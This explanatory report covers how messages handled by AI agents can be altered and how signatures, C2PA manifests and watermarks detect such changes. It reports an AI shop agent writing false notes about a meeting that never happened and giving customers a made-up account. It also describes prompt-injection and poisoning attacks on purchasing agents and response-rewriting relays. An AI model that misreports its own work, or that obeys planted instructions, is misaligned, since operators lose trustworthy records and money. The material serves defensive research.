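# Detecting and Tracing Manipulation in AI-Mediated Communication: Signatures, Watermarks, Logs and Attribution

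## What can be altered between a person, an AI system and a reader

In AI-mediated communication, a computer system writes, edits, summarises or forwards messages on behalf of a person or organisation. Examples include email programs that suggest replies and assistants that read and answer email unattended. Each such system adds places where someone can change a message without the sender or the reader noticing. Techniques for detecting these changes and tracing their source include hashes, signatures, watermarks and logs, most of which are older than today's language models.

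The term "AI-mediated communication" comes from communication research. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines it as mediated communication between people in which a computational agent acts for one of them by modifying, augmenting or generating messages. The paper classifies such systems along several dimensions, of which the two most relevant to tampering are how autonomous the system is and whether it acts for the sender or the receiver. With suggested replies, the sender still picks and edits the text, while a scheduling bot may write to people with nobody watching. Receivers can use AI too, for instance to translate a message or to judge whether its sender is lying. The definition excludes assistants such as Siri, which do not represent anyone, as well as ranking algorithms and email filters.

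Agents that read and send messages by themselves do not fit this definition easily, because a company's agent may write to a supplier's agent without a person reading either side. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) says that with older tools the user remains the communicator and the AI works on the message, whereas newer agents communicate as the person, for example by attending a meeting in their place. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) offers a usable boundary: at least one party must be an agent, and the exchange must originate in a task that a user set, even if another agent gave the immediate instruction. With that extension, AI-mediated communication covers any exchange in which an AI system handles messages for a person or organisation that gave it the job, whether or not someone reads each message.

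Jang and Sundar (2026), in the position paper *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, describe a drawback of this extension. Users of an agent find it hard to tell whether the AI is the source of an action or only a channel for it. They may scrutinise the AI less if they see it as carrying out their own goals, and they may be unable to tell whether a result came from the main agent, a sub-agent, or an outside tool or data source. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) would reject the puzzle, arguing that agentic AI is delegated human agency and that responsibility stays with people. That may settle who is responsible for a wrong payment, but attribution here means identifying which document, account or machine caused it.

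### A changed account number

Suppose a firm uses an AI purchasing assistant that reads supplier emails, drafts replies and requests payments. The firm is the operator, which deploys the system for its users, and another company, the provider, supplies the model. A program called the harness runs the assistant, calls tools for it and usually writes its log. A supplier emails an invoice for 18,400 euros, payable to an account ending in 4417. The assistant files a payment request, a clerk approves it, and the money goes to an account ending in 9902 instead.

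Payment fraud by email doesn't require AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts reported losses from business email compromise at $3 billion for 2025, second only to investment fraud, and doesn't separate out cases that involved an AI system. The assistant changes the number of places where 4417 could have become 9902. There are six: the incoming message, the documents and memory that the assistant consults, the model and its provider, the output, the delivery channel, and the log.

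Anyone can send the firm an email, so the incoming message is the easiest target. An outsider can write from a lookalike address or take over the supplier's real mailbox, and an intermediary that handles the mail can swap the attachment. The outsider can also leave the visible account number unchanged and hide text in the file. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes an invoice that looks legitimate but contains a hidden instruction, which makes the assistant replace the vendor's account number with the attacker's. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows planted text as if its user or operator had written it. These attacks usually leave good evidence, provided the firm keeps the original message with its headers and attachments. A hijacked mailbox leaves less, because the email is technically genuine and the only trace may be an unusual login in the supplier's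 records.

The assistant also consults a vendor list, written procedures and notes from earlier sessions. In one test case of *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), an agent has to compare invoices with vendor and purchase records and report the fraudulent ones. The attack leaves the task unchanged but adds a page of reconciliation notes that explain mismatched bank accounts as leftovers of a bank migration. It also edits the agent's guidance file to make reading the notes part of the normal workflow. The attack is meant to make the agent leave real mismatches out of its fraud report. An administrator at the operator or any colleague with write access could plant such a page.

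Outsiders can also alter an assistant's memory if the assistant saves something from their emails. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that this is possible because language models read everything as one sequence of tokens, with no structural boundary between instructions and data, and cannot reliably tell which source a passage came from. A memory store may record much less than a shared folder with version history, which shows who edited a page and when. However, *MemLineage* (2026) describes a store in which every entry carries a creation time and a signature made with the key of the party that wrote it. Even with full records, an investigator looking for a planted command may not find one, because adversarial content can bias an agent's decision without ordering anything. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation.

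The model itself can also be changed. A provider can retrain it or serve a different one without saying so, an operator can rewrite its standing instructions, and an outsider may have slipped poisoned examples into its training data. A model can also give false information without anyone having tampered with it. When Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small office shop in 2025, the model for a time told customers to pay into an account that it had hallucinated, or made up. The provider's deployment records would show a swapped model, but the firm has no copy of them. The firm can still compare the output with the inputs. If 9902 appears only in the output, the number probably came from the model or from something that handled the text after it.

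Before the output leaves the firm, the operator's software fills templates and reformats text, and an employee may edit the draft. A second AI step may summarise the request for the clerk and garble a digit. The operator, its staff, or an intruder on its machines can alter the text at this stage, and the trace is the difference between the model's raw response and the message sent. A firm that stores only the final version loses that trace. A change may also appear somewhere other than where it began. In an example from *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate, and an instruction planted in a log file causes the agent to add secret settings to the body of the report.

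The delivery channel includes the mail servers and the link between the provider and the agent. Many agents reach their model through a relay or router, a service that forwards requests to one or more providers. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the router ends one encrypted connection and opens another, so it holds the whole exchange in plain text, and the agent cannot tell whether a response is exactly what the provider sent. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free routers. Nine injected malicious code into responses, and 17 touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. Most of the routers showed neither behaviour, but customers had no cryptographic way to check whether theirs was safe.

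Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, built and tested a relay that rewrites only the field the agent acts on (in the running example, the account number in the payment request). The relay then sends the altered draft back to the same model to smooth the surrounding prose, so that the transcript reads like the model's own work. On one benchmark of general agent tasks, this misdirected the agent in 89.1% of cases while the user's task still completed, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection. It is less clear how many people are exposed. Of 25 popular applications where the question applied, 23 accepted the user's own credentials or a custom endpoint, but this measures support for such relays rather than their use. Luo and colleagues hold that nobody can detect the tampering afterwards. That seems right for someone who has only the agent's transcript, but a provider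 that keeps records should still have the original response and the extra request.

The log is the last item that can be altered, and investigators will start with it. The operator can edit it, and so can an intruder with the operator's access. An ordinary text file keeps no record of edits, so evidence has to come from other sources, such as backups, the supplier's sent mail or bank records. Hash chains, which tie each entry to the one before, are designed to make such edits detectable. An AI system that writes its own notes can also write false ones, even if no one can establish that it intended to. In the shop experiment, the agent's internal notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. Even an unaltered log can mislead, because if a dishonest relay changes the model's response before it reaches the harness, the harness will record the altered response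 as the model's.

### The basic cryptographic tools

A cryptographic hash is a function that turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. Under the widely used function SHA-256, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. NIST, the US standards institute, specifies such functions as a means of detecting whether a message has changed since someone computed its digest. A simple checksum, such as the sum of a number's digits, would miss some changes, because 4417 and 7144 both give 16. Two inputs can also share a cryptographic digest, but with a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair. The supplier could read the invoice's digest over the phone, and the firm could recompute it to check that the two match. But if the digest travels in the same email as the invoice, a forger can replace both.

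A shared-key authentication code is calculated with a secret key *K* that the supplier and the firm agree on beforehand. The supplier sends the invoice *m* with a tag *t* = MAC(*K*, *m*), and the firm recomputes the tag from the invoice it receives. A forger who changes 4417 to 9902 cannot produce the matching tag without *K*. But the firm also has *K* and could have made the tag itself, so a court can conclude from the tag only that either the supplier or the firm made it.

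Digital signatures remove that ambiguity by using two keys. The supplier signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, one of the standard schemes, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. Suppose the invoice's digest is 4. The supplier computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16, as the signature. The firm computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the digest of the invoice it received. If someone has changed the account number, the invoice has a different digest, say 9, and the check fails. Real keys have hundreds of digits, and real schemes pad the digest before signing it.

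The firm still has to know that (33, 3) is the supplier's key and not a fraudster's. A certificate is a signed statement of this from a certificate authority, whose own public key the firm already trusts. It might state that (33, 3) belongs to the supplier's domain until 31 December. If a thief copies the supplier's private key in March, the authority revokes the certificate by publishing a notice that nobody should rely on it, but this helps only those who check for such notices. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for regular updates to the lists of trusted signers as incidents come to light.

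Revoking the certificate for a stolen key also casts doubt on the signatures the supplier made before the theft. Trusted timestamps can show that those signatures are older. Under IETF's *RFC 3161* (2001), a time-stamping authority vouches that data existed before a given moment, typically by signing the data's digest together with the time. Suppose the supplier signs an invoice and has it timestamped on 3 March, a thief takes the key on 10 March, and the certificate authority revokes the certificate on 12 March. The supplier's invoice still verifies. If the thief forges an invoice on 15 March and dates it 3 March, the thief cannot get a matching timestamp. However, a forgery signed and timestamped on 11 March will verify unless the certificate authority sets the revocation date back to the day of the theft.

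### Four claims, and two further distinctions

People who call a message "verified" may mean that its bytes are unchanged, that the sender is who they say, that its history is as recorded, or that its content is true. A matching hash supports the claim that the bytes are unchanged, if the digest came by a secure route. A valid signature with a trusted certificate supports that claim and the sender's identity, though strictly it shows only that somebody with the sender's key signed these bytes. Checking the message's history requires a record of its origin and edits, such as the signed manifest that the C2PA standard attaches to a file, and that record can be intact even if the signer left something out.

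None of the tools can verify the fourth claim. Young and colleagues write that validated provenance, the recorded origin and history of a piece of content, "is not proof that the content is true", and that trust in it depends on trust in the signer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with its American, Canadian and British counterparts, describes such metadata as claims by an entity that verifiably signs them. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) gives a commercial example in which a seller with the right domain, the right payment address and a real service charges 30% above its own listed price, and every identity check correctly raises no alert.

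Failure at one level also proves little about the others. If the supplier prints a correct invoice and scans it, the bytes change and the signature is lost, but 4417 is still the right account. The Australian guidance similarly warns against automatically trusting media less when provenance information is missing, since people withhold it for privacy and other legitimate reasons.

All six tools are tamper-evident, meaning they let someone detect an alteration afterwards but don't prevent it. If the signature on the invoice fails and the assistant requests the payment anyway, the firm has strong evidence of the alteration but still loses the money. Preventing the loss requires a rule that acts on the result of the check, or one that limits the damage whatever the result. *A2AS* suggests two rules of the second kind for its invoice case: keeping the assistant read-only so that it cannot schedule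 payments, and requiring a person to confirm sensitive values such as bank accounts. Such rules can stop a theft but may leave no record of who attempted it.

A failed signature check shows that the invoice changed at some point after signing, but not who changed it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes credentials in which a user signs over specified powers to an identified agent, so that others can trace the agent's actions back to that grant. This would link the payment request to the firm's assistant, but the clerk already knew that. Finding out where 9902 came from requires comparing copies kept by different parties. If 4417 appears in the supplier's sent mail, on the firm's mail server and in the provider's record of the model's response, but the harness logged 9902 when the response arrived, the change happened between the provider and the harness, and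 the relay's operator should be asked about it.

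## Signing content so that later changes show

An ordinary signature on a file fails after any change, even one that everyone approves of. If a newspaper crops a signed photograph, its readers can no longer check the photographer's signature against the version they see. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes a standard that instead keeps a signed history inside the file and adds an entry at each edit. Each entry is called a manifest, or a Content Credential. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), camera makers have built the standard into firmware since October 2023, and Adobe's Creative Cloud and image generators attach manifests to their output.

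### A manifest for one generated image

Suppose the supplier in the invoice example uses an AI image generator to make a picture of a warehouse for its catalogue. Under version 2.3 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* standard (2026), the generator's software attaches a manifest made up of assertions, a claim and a signature.

Assertions are labelled statements about the picture. One records the action "created", with a code meaning that a trained algorithm made the picture. Others may hold a thumbnail or the prompt. The hard binding is also an assertion, and it contains a hash of the file that ties the manifest to this picture alone.

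The claim lists the assertions with the hash of each. It separates assertions the signer created from those the software gathered elsewhere, such as a caption the user typed. C2PA attributes only the created assertions to the signer, so a manifest with a valid signature can contain a false caption that nobody vouched for.

The software then signs the claim. Because the claim contains the hash of every assertion, and the hard binding contains the hash of the picture, a single signature covers both the assertions and the picture. The software also attaches a certificate for its signing key. Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, these certificates have named hardware or software rather than a person. Here the certificate would name the image generator, and the supplier would not appear unless someone added an optional identity assertion. To find out who ordered the picture, an investigator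 would have to ask the company that runs the generator for its account records.

Anyone can make a certificate with the generator's name on it. C2PA therefore keeps a trust list of certificate authorities that may issue certificates for signing manifests. A signature made with a homemade certificate can still be mathematically correct, but a validator should not report the signer as trusted.

Next, the software sends a hash derived from the signature to a time-stamping authority and stores the signed date beside the signature. C2PA recommends this step but does not require it. Without a timestamp, the manifest stops being valid when the signing certificate expires or the certificate authority revokes it.

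All of this has to go into the JPEG file, which creates a circular problem, because the manifest contains a hash of the file it is part of. C2PA solves this by leaving the manifest out of the hash. The software reserves some space, say bytes 2,000 to 41,999 of a 500,000-byte file, and hashes the other 460,000 bytes. It writes the hash and the excluded range into the hard binding, signs the claim, and fills any leftover space with zeros. For JPEG and similar formats, C2PA prefers a variant that identifies parts of the file by named block instead of byte position.

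A C2PA hard binding lists the byte ranges to skip when hashing a file, and the hash covers anything an attacker adds outside those ranges. The usual alternative is to list the bytes to hash. C2PA rejected this in its guidance for implementers because an attacker could add content outside the listed ranges and change what the viewer sees without changing the hash.

### A crop and a second manifest

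The supplier's designer now crops the picture in a photo editor that supports the standard. The old hard binding doesn't match the cropped picture, but the editor copies the old manifest unchanged into the new file. It adds a second manifest, which records that the designer opened and cropped an existing picture. This manifest has its own hard binding for the cropped version and an ingredient assertion, which gives the address and hash of the first manifest and identifies the original picture as the parent. The editor signs the second manifest with its own key.

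C2PA calls the last manifest in the file the active one, and only its hard binding can match the file. Someone who receives the cropped picture can still verify the image generator's signature on the first manifest, but can't check that the original pixels matched that manifest, because those pixels are gone. They have to rely on the photo editor, which has to validate each ingredient when importing it and record the result. An editor that is badly written or designed to deceive could record that validation succeeded when it didn't.

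The history can also have gaps. If the designer retouches the picture in a program that ignores C2PA, no manifest will describe the retouching. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that verification cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. Later software can still add a new active manifest, and C2PA (2025) says people can then trust the file based on who signed it last.

Automated services can add manifests too. *AI Content Provenance is Gaining Momentum* describes a service from Fastly, a content delivery company, that resizes and compresses images for websites. The service strips metadata by default to save space, but customers can have it keep the existing manifest and sign a new one that covers the resizing. Software can also add a statement without changing the image by using an update manifest, which has no hard binding of its own.

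### What the validator checks

For the cropped picture, the checks run in this order:

1. The validator locates the active manifest, which here is the photo editor's.
2. It finds and reads the claim.
3. It verifies the signature on the claim.
4. It checks the timestamp, if there is one.
5. It checks any information about whether the certificate authority has revoked the certificate.
6. It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the claim.
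7. It checks the ingredients, which here means the image generator's manifest.
8. It hashes the picture, apart from the excluded range, and compares the result with the hard binding.

C2PA's security guidance distinguishes three results. Content is well-formed if the validator can parse it without syntax errors. It is valid if it also passes the checks above, and trusted if the signer's certificate leads back to an authority on a trust list.

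If one byte of the pixel data changes, only the last check fails. The signature is still valid, so a program that verified only the signature would miss the change. The failed check also doesn't show which pixels changed.

A forger may instead alter the manifest to make the generated warehouse pass for a photograph. If the forger changes the code for algorithmic media in the generator's assertion, the assertion's hash no longer matches the one in the claim. The forger can correct the hash in the claim, but then the claim's signature fails, and only the generator's private key can produce a new one. Changing a byte in the leftover padding may cause no failure. C2PA requires signing software to ensure that changes to excluded bytes cannot alter how other software interprets the file.

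### When the manifest is missing

Deleting the whole manifest is much easier than forging one. Deletion leaves an ordinary JPEG with the same pixels and nothing for the validator to check. C2PA acknowledges that the standard offers no protection against complete removal. Usually no attacker is involved, since screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths remove manifests, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out. A missing manifest therefore suggests tampering only to someone with a reason to expect one, such as a picture desk whose own photographers all use signing cameras.

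C2PA's remedy is to keep a second copy of the manifest in an online repository and use a soft binding (a watermark in the picture or a perceptual hash of it) to find that copy. In one scenario from C2PA's guidance, a man takes a journalist's video of civil unrest from several years ago, removes her manifest, signs his own, and presents the video as recent. A news producer looks up the soft binding, finds the journalist's manifest with its earlier timestamp, and rejects the newer one. This works only if the journalist chose to deposit her manifest before she published.

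### Manifests in plain text

AI assistants write many of their messages in plain text, which has no metadata block to hold a manifest. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard added a way to hide the manifest in the text itself. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors. They normally tell software which variant of the preceding character to display, such as a colour emoji instead of a black-and-white symbol. A byte also has 256 possible values, so C2PA assigns one selector to each value and writes the manifest as a string of selectors.

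Encypher, a company that describes itself as the author of C2PA's text specification, publishes a free library for this. The library puts the string at the end of the text, with a fixed marker in front so that validators can find it. A 5,000-byte manifest adds more than 5,000 invisible characters to the 44 ordinary ones in the message "Pay 18,400 euros to the account ending 4417." Most selectors take four bytes each, so the message grows by nearly 20,000 bytes but looks the same on the screen.

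The hard binding hashes the ordinary characters and leaves out the invisible ones. If someone changes 4417 to 9902 and keeps the rest, the hash no longer matches and the validator reports it. If someone retypes the sentence with the new number, the new text has no manifest, so the validator has nothing to check. Deleting the manifest is also easy, because Encypher's library has a function that returns the manifest and the clean text separately. The method can therefore catch accidental changes and careless forgers, but a competent forger will send unsigned text, as most text already is.

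Honest handling can also break verification. The invisible characters survive copy and paste, according to Encypher's documentation, so a clerk can copy only the last sentence of a signed email and bring the invisible string along with it. The hash will then not match, although the sentence is accurate. If the clerk pastes two signed messages into one document, the library treats the two manifests as an error. A firm might also strip invisible characters from incoming mail to protect its assistant from hidden instructions, which would remove the manifests too.

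Constable and Hadley (2026) raised the scheme with the Unicode Technical Committee in January, in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*. They made no proposal but argued that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that violates Unicode's rules for variation selectors. They conceded that the relevant section of the standard does not explicitly mention conformance, and asked whether that section should be clearer. If they are right, a program that follows Unicode strictly would have little reason to preserve the selectors.

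The committee had already considered a proposal for two invisible characters that would declare text to be AI-related. It generally agreed that such information belongs in higher-level markup, because invisible control characters can break text search and display, and Unicode has abandoned several earlier attempts of this kind. Constable and Hadley accept that this objection applies less to C2PA's design, which places the characters where they are unlikely to interfere. They suspect that the EU AI Act, which requires providers to give generated text a machine-readable mark, has made the issue more urgent, and they expect at least Microsoft to argue that plain text should be exempt. They also ask whether Unicode should seek a formal liaison with C2PA.

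Version 2.4, which C2PA released in April 2026, defines two more methods for structured text, according to Encypher. Source code and similar files can hold the manifest, or a link to it, in a comment, and a web page can hold either in its header. A plain email body still needs the invisible characters.

### The 2026 security analysis

All of this assumes that the standard's checks work as C2PA intends. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a preprint they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. The team came from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), the forensics company Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency. Krawetz has been evaluating C2PA since 2021, according to UMBC.

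The researchers modelled the exchange between signing software, time-stamping authority and validator as a protocol, and used formal methods to look for cases where the parties end up with inconsistent information. This kind of analysis assumes the underlying cryptography is sound and tests whether the designers have combined the parts correctly. The researchers also ran files through several validators and compared the results. Finally, they reviewed version 0.1 of C2PA's conformance programme, which certifies products.

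They judged C2PA against five goals. Two are C2PA's own: a validator should detect tampering with the manifest and changes to the file outside the excluded ranges. The researchers added that signer and validator should agree on the timestamp, that validators with the same version and trust lists should agree with each other, and that a validator should detect a change to any byte of the file. They conclude that C2PA fails all five. Its failures on the three added goals are criticisms of the design, since C2PA never promised to meet them. C2PA fails its own two goals mainly because revocation checks are weak, and a validator that accepts a stolen key cannot detect changes signed with it.

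The formal analysis found that an attacker can replace a timestamp, because the timestamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. When the researchers did this to a test image, validators displayed the new date without a warning. An honest time-stamping authority certifies only the current time, so the obvious use is to make an old picture look new while its signing certificate is still valid. For example, someone could present a picture of last spring's flood as this week's. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest putting evidence of the time into a timestamped assertion that the signer also signs, so that replacing it would invalidate the signature.

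Golaszewski and colleagues also found that validators disagreed about whether some images were valid and whether some were AI-generated. They blame missing version information, permissive rules and a certification process that does not examine source code. C2PA's compatibility rules make some disagreement likely, because a validator is required to support only one version of the standard and may ignore the parts of a manifest it doesn't support while processing the rest. Errors in individual programs can cause further disagreement. TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (2026) reports that developers of a validator for the website system Drupal corrected several faults that could lead to a wrong verdict on a signed file.

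### Revocation and the Nikon Z6 III

C2PA left revocation checks optional to protect viewers' privacy. The only method it allows is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the viewer's software queries the certificate authority about a specific certificate. The authority can then learn that someone at the viewer's internet address is looking at a file signed with that certificate. C2PA describes a similar danger with manifests on remote servers, where an attacker who runs the server could record who has viewed a file. In countries that prosecute people for viewing certain content, this could put the viewer's life at risk.

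Nikon's Z6 III camera shows what can happen without the check. The camera is supposed to sign only images it captures, but Adam Horshack showed how to make it sign an AI-generated one. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Golaszewski and colleagues report that more than six months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still marked the signature as valid. Another conforming validator, Verifieddit, marked it as invalid, but neither tool reported the revocation. SoftwareSeni's *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026*, a company blog post, attributes the problem to the default settings of tools such as c2patool. When users turn the check on, images signed with the compromised certificates fail validation, as they should.

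As a compromise, C2PA recommends that signing software fetch the certificate's status when it signs and store it in the manifest, so that viewers don't need to contact anyone to check it. But the stored status cannot reflect a later revocation, and a forger has no reason to add a newer status.

Golaszewski and colleagues would make revocation checks mandatory and allow certificate revocation lists, which C2PA expressly forbids. The viewer's software would download an authority's complete list of revoked certificates and search it locally, so the authority would not learn which certificate the viewer was checking. They consider this much better for privacy than OCSP, and their argument seems strong. The main drawback would probably be the size of the lists if millions of cameras and phones had their own certificates.

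### Excluded bytes and the Pixel 10 Pro

C2PA also defends exclusion ranges on privacy grounds. A photographer may want to publish a signed picture without revealing where they took it. If the hard binding covered the location data, deleting that data would make the check fail. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the GPS data in an excluded range, so the owner can remove it later, but anyone else can also replace it. Golaszewski and colleagues inserted a false location into a Pixel 10 Pro photo, and the conforming validator Proofmode Verify displayed the false location and detected no alteration.

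One possible defence is that nobody had signed the location. Under C2PA's rules, the signer does not vouch for metadata outside the manifest, even if the hard binding covers it. A camera maker must put a location in a created assertion to vouch for it. This is a fair reading of the standard, but someone who sees a location displayed beside a valid signature will probably assume that the signature covers it. C2PA also advises signing software to include such metadata in the hard binding where possible, and the phone did not do so for the GPS data.

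The phone had C2PA's highest security rating, Assurance Level 2. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's camera app had reached it. C2PA's security levels mostly measure how well a product protects its signing key, its software environment and the content it is about to sign. An app can protect all three well and still leave the location open to changes after signing.

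Golaszewski and colleagues recommend protecting the whole file and using additional signatures to handle redaction. A camera could sign the location separately. The owner could then delete the location and its signature, but an attacker who inserted a different location would have no valid signature for it. C2PA also already lets a later manifest remove an assertion from an earlier one if it declares the removal. That would protect a location stored as an assertion too, but the owner would need software that can sign a new manifest.

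### Expired credentials and the Arizona image

Some manifests fail validation even though nobody has changed the file. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's C2PA pilot programme passed validation in January 2025, but a year later the same file failed in both validators named by Golaszewski and colleagues. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates and note that some signed media become unverifiable within months. US federal law, however, requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

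A trusted timestamp is supposed to prevent this, but many signing devices do not add one. Camera Bits, which makes software for press photographers, wrote on its blog that most cameras that sign with C2PA do not include timestamps, according to PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026). A camera in the field may have no internet connection when it signs.

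C2PA allows others to add the timestamp later, provided the certificate has not yet expired. Canon has built a service for newsrooms around this idea. The service applies public certificates and trusted timestamps to the manifests that cameras produce, according to Digital Camera World's *Canon rolls out C2PA-compliant image verification for professional newsrooms*. An archive that receives signed pictures from elsewhere would need to run a similar routine before the certificates expire.

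### Certification and what has changed since

The conformance programme is supposed to catch faulty products. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* claims that the programme ensures implementations behave consistently and predictably. Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves, that nobody examines how the product functions, and that the programme sets no security requirements for validators. C2PA describes a stricter process, in which applicants submit evidence and certificate authorities analyse a product's architecture and security before issuing a certificate. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the detailed requirements C2PA describes apply to products that sign content, while the contradictory verdicts came from products that validate it.

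Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. That seems right where a decision depends on the date, the location or a validator's default settings. Their conclusion is less clearly right for a firm that only wants to know whether a picture has changed since its own employee signed it. None of the four examples in the researchers' summary involves altered pixels under a signature whose certificate was still valid. The firm can also choose its validator and require it to check for revoked certificates.

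Golaszewski and colleagues report that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions. They had complained about missing version information, and version 2.3 lets signing software declare which version of the standard it followed, but the declaration is optional and validators may ignore it. Version 2.3 also still leaves timestamps optional and allows exclusion ranges. The researchers say version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

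C2PA does not appear to have published a direct reply to the study. Its September 2025 question-and-answer paper, which predates the study, defends the use of standard certificates, the option of adding timestamps later and the conformance programme. It also distinguishes the specification from products that implement it badly. Bad implementation can explain some of the contradictory verdicts, but not the replaceable timestamps or optional revocation checks, which are part of the specification. In a post written after August 2, 2026, Fastly still called 2.4 the latest version of the specification.

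## Watermarking AI-generated text, images and audio

A watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself, in the choice of words, the pixels or the sound. A detector with the right key or decoder can find it. This makes a watermark harder to delete than a C2PA manifest, which anyone can remove without changing the content it describes.

Text watermarks usually use a secret key to influence which words a language model picks. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The watermark makes this draw, called sampling, depend on the key.

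### Green lists and false accusations

In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the most widely studied text watermark. Before the model generates each token, the software hashes the secret key with the preceding token or tokens and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. The lists change with the preceding text, so a word can be green in one sentence and red in the next.

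The software does this by adding a fixed bonus to each green token's score before the model converts the scores into probabilities. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight existing text watermarks with a new one, describes a bonus of 2 as the usual value. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% chance of coming next, and only "grey" is green. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of "grey" by e², or about 7.4, which raises its chance to 88%. But if a red token has a 99.9% chance, the bonus raises a green alternative only from 0.1% to 0.7%, so the model still nearly always writes the red token.

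The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the prompt. It recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If *G* of *T* tokens are green, and the green list holds a fraction γ of the vocabulary, the test is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance predicts. The denominator is the standard deviation of that number in text written without the key.

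With γ = 0.5, suppose a text of 200 tokens has 130 green ones. The count expected by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 human-written texts would score this high. A text of 50 tokens with 33 green has almost the same green share (66% instead of 65%), but the expected count is 25 and the standard deviation is about 3.5, so z is only about 2.3. Roughly one human-written text in 60 would score this high.

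Suppose a company checks 10,000 messages of 50 tokens each. Its staff wrote 9,900 of them and a model wrote the other 100. If the company flags every message with at least 33 green tokens, it will wrongly flag about 160 of the staff's messages. Even if it also flags all 100 of the model's messages, most of the flagged messages will be the staff's. If each message had 200 tokens and the threshold were 130, the company would probably flag none of the staff's messages.

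These figures assume that each token in human text has the same chance of being green, independently of the others. Repetition breaks the assumption, because the same phrase in the same context gets the same colours every time. A detector can correct for this by counting each repeated sequence only once. The green share of human text may also differ slightly from γ, so Carmona and colleagues replace γ in the formula with that share.

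### Gumbel and tournament sampling

A green list changes the model's probabilities, while other schemes change only the source of the random numbers. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are just as random, but someone who knows pi can later work out how the players chose them.

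Scott Aaronson proposed the original version, known as Gumbel-max sampling, in 2022. For each possible next token *i*, with probability *pᵢ*, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to calculate a number *rᵢ* between 0 and 1. It picks the token with the largest value of *rᵢ* to the power 1/*pᵢ*. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and an *r* of 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and an *r* of 0.9. "Overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 and "grey" scores 0.9^(1/0.4) = 0.77, so the software picks "grey". The key gives different numbers in other contexts, and across those with the same probabilities the software still picks "overcast" 60% of the time.

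The detector recalculates *r* for each token in the text and adds up the values of −ln(1 − *r*). A token written without the key adds 1 on average. If the model gave two tokens equal probability, the watermarked generator picked the one with the higher *r*, which raises the average to 1.5. With four equally likely tokens, the average is about 2.1. If the model gave a single token a probability of 1, the key had no effect on the choice, and the average is 1, as in human text.

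Predictable text therefore carries little watermark signal, whatever the scheme. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Newton's *Principia* where the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark cannot influence the choice. Code is another hard case, as *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) points out, although comments and variable names leave some room for choice. In the payment request "Pay 18,400 euros to the account ending 4417", the model cannot vary the amount or the account number, which are the parts a thief would want to change.

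SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token through a knockout tournament. It samples several candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, so the same token can enter more than once. It then uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each candidate a 0 or a 1 for each round. In each round, it compares candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher number, breaking ties at random. The winner of the final round becomes the next token in the text.

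Suppose there is a single round with two candidates, and "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. If the key gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0, "grey" has a 75% chance of winning, because it loses only when both candidates are "overcast". The key may reverse these values in another context, and neither word is favored in the long run. Across all contexts, 62.5% of winning words have a value of 1, compared with 50% of words in text written without the key. The detector looks for this surplus of ones, and further rounds provide more evidence per token.

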